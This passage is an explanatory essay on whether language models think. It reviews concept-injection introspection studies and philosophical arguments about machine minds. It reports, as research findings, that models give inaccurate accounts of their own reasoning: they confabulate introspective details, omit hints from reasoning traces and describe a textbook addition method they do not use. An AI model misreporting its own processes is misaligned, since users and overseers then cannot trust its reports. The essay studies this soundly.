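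At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. It had to report the detection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own writing. The models Anthropic had released never claimed to detect a concept in 100 trials without one, so their false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Planting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. But Lindsey could not verify the rest of what it said, such as its claim that a thought felt "overly intense", and he thinks it may have made such details up.

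Another of his experiments resembles the swapped-photograph study. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's own reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though it had not chosen it. This suggests that the model judged what it had meant from its earlier internal states and not just from the text.

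*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect a concept in 54% of usable replies and Llama in 32%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. The paper compares this to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people.

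Some of the detections may also come from a tendency to agree. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these questions, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

Models may also detect more than they report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing an internal direction linked to refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its rate of detecting concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The study also found that largely separate parts of the network detect a concept and name it. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect a concept about as often whether or not one was present. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection in another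 model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The most serious criticism is that the models may be responding to anything unusual, with no particular sensitivity to changes in their internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they planted no concept but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with one. Models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. They couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when the researchers offered a text prompt as a possible explanation.

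Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own state, not just react to it. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large, but nobody would call that introspection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) responds to this criticism with a test that includes sham trials and disturbances whose impact matches that of the planted concept. A model that passed would have shown only that it can report a concept, and might still be unable to report how it gets from one thought to the next.

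### Comparing the two kinds of report

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What they report | Reasons for a choice, or thoughts during a task | Steps in a trace, a method described afterwards, or a planted concept |
| What researchers can check it against | What they secretly varied, response times and eye movements | Hints they added, and internal vectors they can read and change |
| How it fails | People deny a real influence or defend a choice they didn't make | Traces omit a hint, and explanations describe a textbook method or name an apple |

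When people or models explain their own choices, their explanations are no evidence of special access if an outsider can explain the choices just as well. Singh and colleagues describe a similar test by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had the same information about it. But Binder and colleagues had trained the first model to predict its own behaviour, and it might have done so by simulating its response without representing how it produces one.

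An inaccurate account of how an answer was reached doesn't show that there was no reasoning. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Many people then quickly solved the problem by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but few mentioned his hint. Similarly, Claude's false explanation that it carried the 1 doesn't make its method of adding any less systematic. Whether that method counts as reasoning depends on how it works, and Claude's explanation is poor evidence either way.

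Models and people both confabulate, but *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* warns that the patterns differ and that the causes probably do too. P.S. gave a false explanation because surgery had kept the information from reaching the half of his brain that spoke. Claude probably described carrying the 1 because its training text contains many descriptions of addition but none of its own method. Some cases may share a cause, since neither shoppers nor models usually get feedback on whether their explanations of themselves are right. Researchers could test this by giving accurate feedback to both and seeing whether their explanations improve in the same way.

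## How to judge machine reasoning without a settled theory of thinking

Psychologists have no accepted theory of thinking against which people could check language models. It doesn't follow that nobody can deny that models think, that nobody can affirm it, or that the question is empty, though different people have drawn each of these conclusions.

### What follows from not having a theory

Denying that a language model thinks requires reasons, and a theory of thinking is only one source of them. People who say that nobody can deny that models think assume that a denial requires a theory, but everyone can say that a photocopier doesn't think without one. If a model turned out to take every answer from a stored table, then on almost any account of human thinking that would be a good reason to deny that it thinks. Defenders of models are right about a narrower point, which is that a critic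 who says models don't think because they work differently from people has to name a difference, give evidence of it and explain why it matters.

Davies (2026), by contrast, argues in *We Can't Prove Humans Think, So Why Need Proof AI Thinks?* that computer programs contain no unknowns, so anyone who says a machine thinks should be able to point to the lines of the program that do the thinking. He doesn't ask for the same proof about people, because nobody knows what the equivalent lines in a brain would be. Part of his argument is about conscious experiences, such as seeing red, but he applies the same standard to thinking.

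The program that runs a language model is explicit, but it consists mostly of instructions for multiplying and adding. The model's behavior depends on billions of weights that nobody wrote, and researchers understand only a small part of what those weights do. The standard would also become stricter for people if neuroscientists discovered tomorrow how the brain carries a digit from one column to the next, although nothing about people would have changed. People already know that their friends think, even though they have no theory of how. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* points out that people can lack direct knowledge of something and still know it.

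Not knowing whether language models think doesn't mean the question has no answer. Nobody knows whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but he either did or didn't. The question about models could still have no answer if, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest is possible, models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no definite fact about how words like "belief" apply to them. That may be true, but the argument for it would have to rest on what models are like rather than on our ignorance about people.

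### Recognising water before its chemistry

People recognised water for thousands of years before chemists found, in the 1780s, that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. They started from clear examples such as rain and rivers, and counted other liquids as water if they seemed to be the same stuff.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend judging whether language models think without first settling what thinking is. A biologist finds frogs before she has a theory of what makes something a frog. We can test whether someone speaks Mandarin by having her talk with Mandarin speakers, although linguists still disagree about what a language is. Anyone who watches a humanoid robot cross a room can see that it walks and conclude that walking doesn't require muscles.

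Clear examples are less helpful with unclear cases. Alchemists called strong alcohol *aqua vitae*, the water of life, and nitric acid *aqua fortis*, strong water. Both are clear liquids, and only chemistry showed how little they have in common with rain. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, looks just like ordinary water, but a mouse that drinks nothing else will die. Chemists know exactly what heavy water is, but people could still reasonably disagree about whether it is really water.

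A woman working out whether to cycle to a meeting is clearly thinking. Whether a language model thinks is unclear, because its writing resembles hers but it lacks a human body and history. A theory that explained clear cases like hers might one day show whether models work the same way. But even if we fully understood how models work, people might still dispute whether to call it thinking, just as they can dispute whether heavy water is water despite understanding its chemistry.

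Walking is a convenient example for Cappelen and Dever because anything that moves on its legs in the right way is walking, whatever is inside it. If thinking depends partly on the process inside, as Block's lookup machine suggests, watching what a model does can't so easily settle whether it thinks.

### Why people credit each other with thought

John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people have minds. As Philosophy Talk explains it, I have a mind, and you are human and behave and use language much as I do, so you probably have one too. The argument's weakness is that it generalises from one case. Someone who notices a box of tissues in one car on a motorway has little reason to think the other two hundred cars contain one.

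Many philosophers therefore prefer an inference to the best explanation. They conclude that other people have thoughts because nothing else explains what people do nearly as well. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on other minds adds a more recent suggestion, that we can know what someone is thinking because she tells us.

Other people have bodies and origins like ours, which is evidence that they have minds like ours, but we can't use this evidence for models. *Deflating Deflationism* quotes the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who thought this shouldn't matter much. He argued that we could infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing him, so it would be arbitrary to deny a mind to a machine that wrote such letters. The paper accepts that meeting someone face to face gives us more evidence, but adds that skin and a circulatory system seem irrelevant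 in principle to having a mind.

A body could be irrelevant to whether something thinks but still relevant to how we can tell. If two people have the same kind of brain, similar letters from them probably have similar causes. Harnad's pen-pal example is convincing partly because we assume that letters come from people. A reader who learned that a company had trained the pen-pal to continue millions of other people's letters would want to investigate further.

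We believe other people think partly because they behave as we do, and partly because thinking best explains their behaviour. Both reasons can apply to language models too, although training on human text is a rival explanation for much of what models write. For the same reason, a model's reports of its own thoughts are much weaker evidence than a friend's. However, researchers can examine a model's internal states directly.

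### Going by everyday judgement

Judging a mind by its conversation is an old idea. Freire and colleagues note that Descartes believed the only reliable outward sign of thought was using words that fit the context. He also denied that animals think, which suggests that the sign can be wrong.

Cappelen and Dever trust such judgements much more than most philosophers do. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, they say, anyone can observe that it understands the question and answers it. They then add a series of links:

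- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something believes it.
- Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
- Anything that can choose answers and actions to suit its goals can reason.

They conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. Each link is a reasonable presumption that further evidence could overturn.

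They answer people who doubt the first step by pointing out that hardly anyone mistakes a pavement for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. They put people's accuracy at detecting minds well above 99%. They think the early chatbot ELIZA, the obvious counterexample, fooled people only briefly. In one transcript, a vice-president who didn't know the other party was ELIZA wrote "this is ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

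But people built up this record when nearly everything that talked was a person. A detector that responded only to animal bodies and fluent language would have done almost as well, so the record isn't evidence that people detect anything more. A 2023 essay in Vox similarly argues that listeners' guesses about what a speaker means work very well when every speaker has intentions, but may mislead people who talk to language models.

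Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't seem to judge by outward form, since they attribute thoughts to fictional creatures however strange their bodies are. But the author decides whether a talking teapot thinks, so a reader can hardly be wrong about it. Fiction therefore shows how freely people attribute thoughts, but not how accurately.

They also appeal to the number of people who describe models in mental terms, citing an analysis by Myra Cheng and colleagues of more than 600,000 research papers. Cheng draws a different lesson from this kind of evidence. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) describe the attribution of human traits to technology as automatic and unconscious, even in experts. If they are right, a million people may agree that a model understands them because they share the same bias, which makes their agreement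 weaker evidence than a million independent judgments would be.

These people seem to mean what they say, though they could still be wrong. Someone who says her fridge is angry will take it back when challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London usually won't.

Cappelen and Dever's best reply is that evidence can be good without being conclusive. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, they say, a good conversation is still evidence even though a Chinese room is possible. This seems right about mere possibilities. But we know that models are trained on human text, so the better comparison is learning that Jones is an actor and the corpse is on a film set.

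How much training on human text weakens the evidence depends on what the model does. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts that training on people's descriptions of their experiences could fully explain a model's descriptions of experiences. But it argues that learning to predict text doesn't rule out learning to reason, since predicting the answer to a new problem may require reasoning.

### Going by what predicts behaviour

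The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict what it will do. If a man is running towards a bus stop, we can suppose he wants to catch the bus and predict he will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about his neurons.

Van Dijk (2025) applies this idea to language models in a chapter of *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* written with three colleagues. Nobody can observe beliefs in other people or in models, so the chapter asks when it is useful to attribute them. A user who supposes that a chatbot has confused two people with the same name knows how to rephrase her question. Engineers landing a rover on Mars would gain little by attributing desires to it, because they can predict its path better with physics.

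One objection is that a useful description can be false. The Vox essay calls it useful to reason as though chatbots had human-like mental lives, but warns against treating this as a theory of how they work. Van Dijk largely agrees, saying that whether we attribute mental states depends on what we gain by it, not on whether the system really has them. Scientists may gain less than users, because they also want their explanations to fit other theories. But on this view, the method only guides how people talk about models and doesn't settle whether a model really makes inferences.

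Interpretationists go further and hold that a system has beliefs if beliefs best explain its behaviour, which would mean that Block's machine has beliefs. They could accept this, or reply that nobody could build the machine. They could add that if we can predict a real system's behaviour in many new situations by attributing beliefs to it, it must have something inside that functions as beliefs. This reply is plausible, but it brings back the question of what is inside the system.

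The method's great advantage is that we can find out when its answer is wrong. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that "it's just multiplying matrices" fits whatever a model does, so it predicts nothing in particular. The claim that a model keeps track of what other people believe predicts that the model will pass new tests of false belief. GPT-3.5's mistakes about the transparent bag of popcorn were evidence against that claim.

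### Looking for representations and plans

Goldstein and Levinstein start from theories of the mind and ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, and whether models are disposed to act on those states. They find good evidence of such representations, which carry information, affect what the model does, support reasoning, and mirror the structure of what they represent.

The evidence on whether language models act on goals of their own is inconclusive. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after playing the one who accepts or refuses, which might be a sign of strategy. Coding agents, which are models that can run programs and edit files, provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, run tests and change the plan when something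 fails. But users set these agents' goals, and each session usually starts afresh. An apparent single goal may also be a mix of tendencies from different stages of training.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. A small change in a question can change a model's behaviour a lot, which makes it hard to say that the model has any lasting beliefs or aims. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today is not the one that wrote a poem yesterday. This helps explain differences between conversations, but it helps less when two wordings of the same request lead to incompatible plans. Another reply is that the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. That could explain almost any behaviour, so it needs independent support. As a fairer test, Goldstein and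 Levinstein suggest checking whether a model's strategy in a game persists when the prompt changes.

Cappelen and Dever object to starting from theories at all, because theories of the mind are more doubtful than the observation that a model has answered a question. Goldstein and Levinstein can reply that they draw on several theories, so their conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. This makes the conclusion safer, but finding representations in a model still wouldn't persuade an enactivist, who denies that cognition is the processing of inner representations.

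### Describing abilities one by one

The Vox essay argues that having a mind is vague in the way that being alive is, so it rejects the principle that everything either has a mind or doesn't. On this view, some cases will be mind-like in some ways and not in others. Biologists can explain how a virus copies itself without deciding whether it is alive. The essay recommends studying models as comparative psychologists study octopuses, one ability at a time and without using people as the standard.

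For example, a profile of a model might record that it follows variables from line to line, loses its place in very long puzzles and describes its own methods badly. Van Dijk adds that ability varies by degree and from task to task, so tests should record more than a pass or a fail. A wrong answer given with 51% confidence is a different failure from one given with 99%. Asking the same question in several ways also gives a better estimate than asking it once. An ability may take a different form in a model than in people. Keller and Eisenmann note that people's understanding of other minds varies with culture and neurology, and they cite a suggestion that a model's would differ in its own way.

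A profile of a system's abilities doesn't settle whether it thinks, since even a pocket calculator has one. We would still have to decide which abilities matter for thinking and how closely they must resemble ours. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this the specificity problem. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when the facts contradict their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of what a belief is, a model without it has no beliefs, but if a belief is only whatever guides a system's choices, even a chess computer has some.

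A defender of profiles can say that we rarely need to decide whether a model thinks. An engineer choosing a model to check contracts needs to know how well it spots contradictions, and being told that it thinks wouldn't change her choice. This is a good reply for engineers, but philosophers who want to know what thinking is will still want to know where the boundary lies. Even for them, a profile gives more to work with than a yes or no.

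### Averaging over theories

People who are unsure which theory of thinking is right might give each one a weight and average the results.

| What thinking requires | Probability that the theory is right | Chance that a model meets it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living body that keeps itself going | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| General procedures that lead from one inner state to another | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
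| Behaviour that beliefs and desires predict well | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.51 |

So the model has a 51% chance of being a thinker, which doesn't mean that it does half of what thinking takes. This probability depends heavily on the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it falls to 37.5%, and nobody has a good way of choosing between the two sets of weights.

The calculation also assumes that the theories describe the same thing and that exactly one of them is right. If they instead give different meanings of "thinking", their average isn't the probability that models think. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. Giving each meaning half the weight would make it 50% likely that a tomato is a fruit, although neither person is unsure about tomatoes. A number like 0.51 could still be the chance that a stranger's remark "models think" is true when we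 don't know which meaning she intends, but asking her would be simpler.

Two people who disagree about whether a model thinks may disagree about the facts or about what "thinking" means. One test is whether they would still disagree if they agreed on everything the model does, including its internal processes. Gottlieb and colleagues count a purely associative process as thinking, while someone else might reserve the word for inference. If both were convinced that a model works only by association, they would still give opposite answers, and no experiment could show which was right. But if they disagreed about whether the model works only by association, experiments could help.

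### Questions that don't have to wait

People can often check a conclusion without knowing what produced it. If a model's answer is that 8,633 is not prime because it equals 89 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

They can also check whether a method is reliable on new cases by trying it on some. If a model solves 95 of 100 fresh problems chosen at random, its success rate on problems of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. The result is much weaker evidence about problems of a different kind, and the same is true when a person takes the test.

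Error patterns can help predict where a system will fail next. *Deflating Deflationism* imagines a student who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor can reasonably suspect that the student has memorised the answers, and predict that he will fail the next unfamiliar test. A language model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may do so because it receives the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as separate letters. We should expect it to have trouble with other spelling questions, but we can't infer much from the mistake about whether it can follow an argument.

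In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. The paper describes models that gave this answer even to a version in which the mother died instead of the father. A user who knows this can watch for mistakes on altered versions of famous problems. People make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it.

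Whether a model thinks doesn't settle whether it matters morally. Goldstein and Levinstein say desires are relevant, because frustrating what someone wants may be one way to harm her, but that mattering morally may also require something more, such as consciousness. A system could reason well without having any interests that people could harm, and a newborn matters morally long before she can follow an argument.
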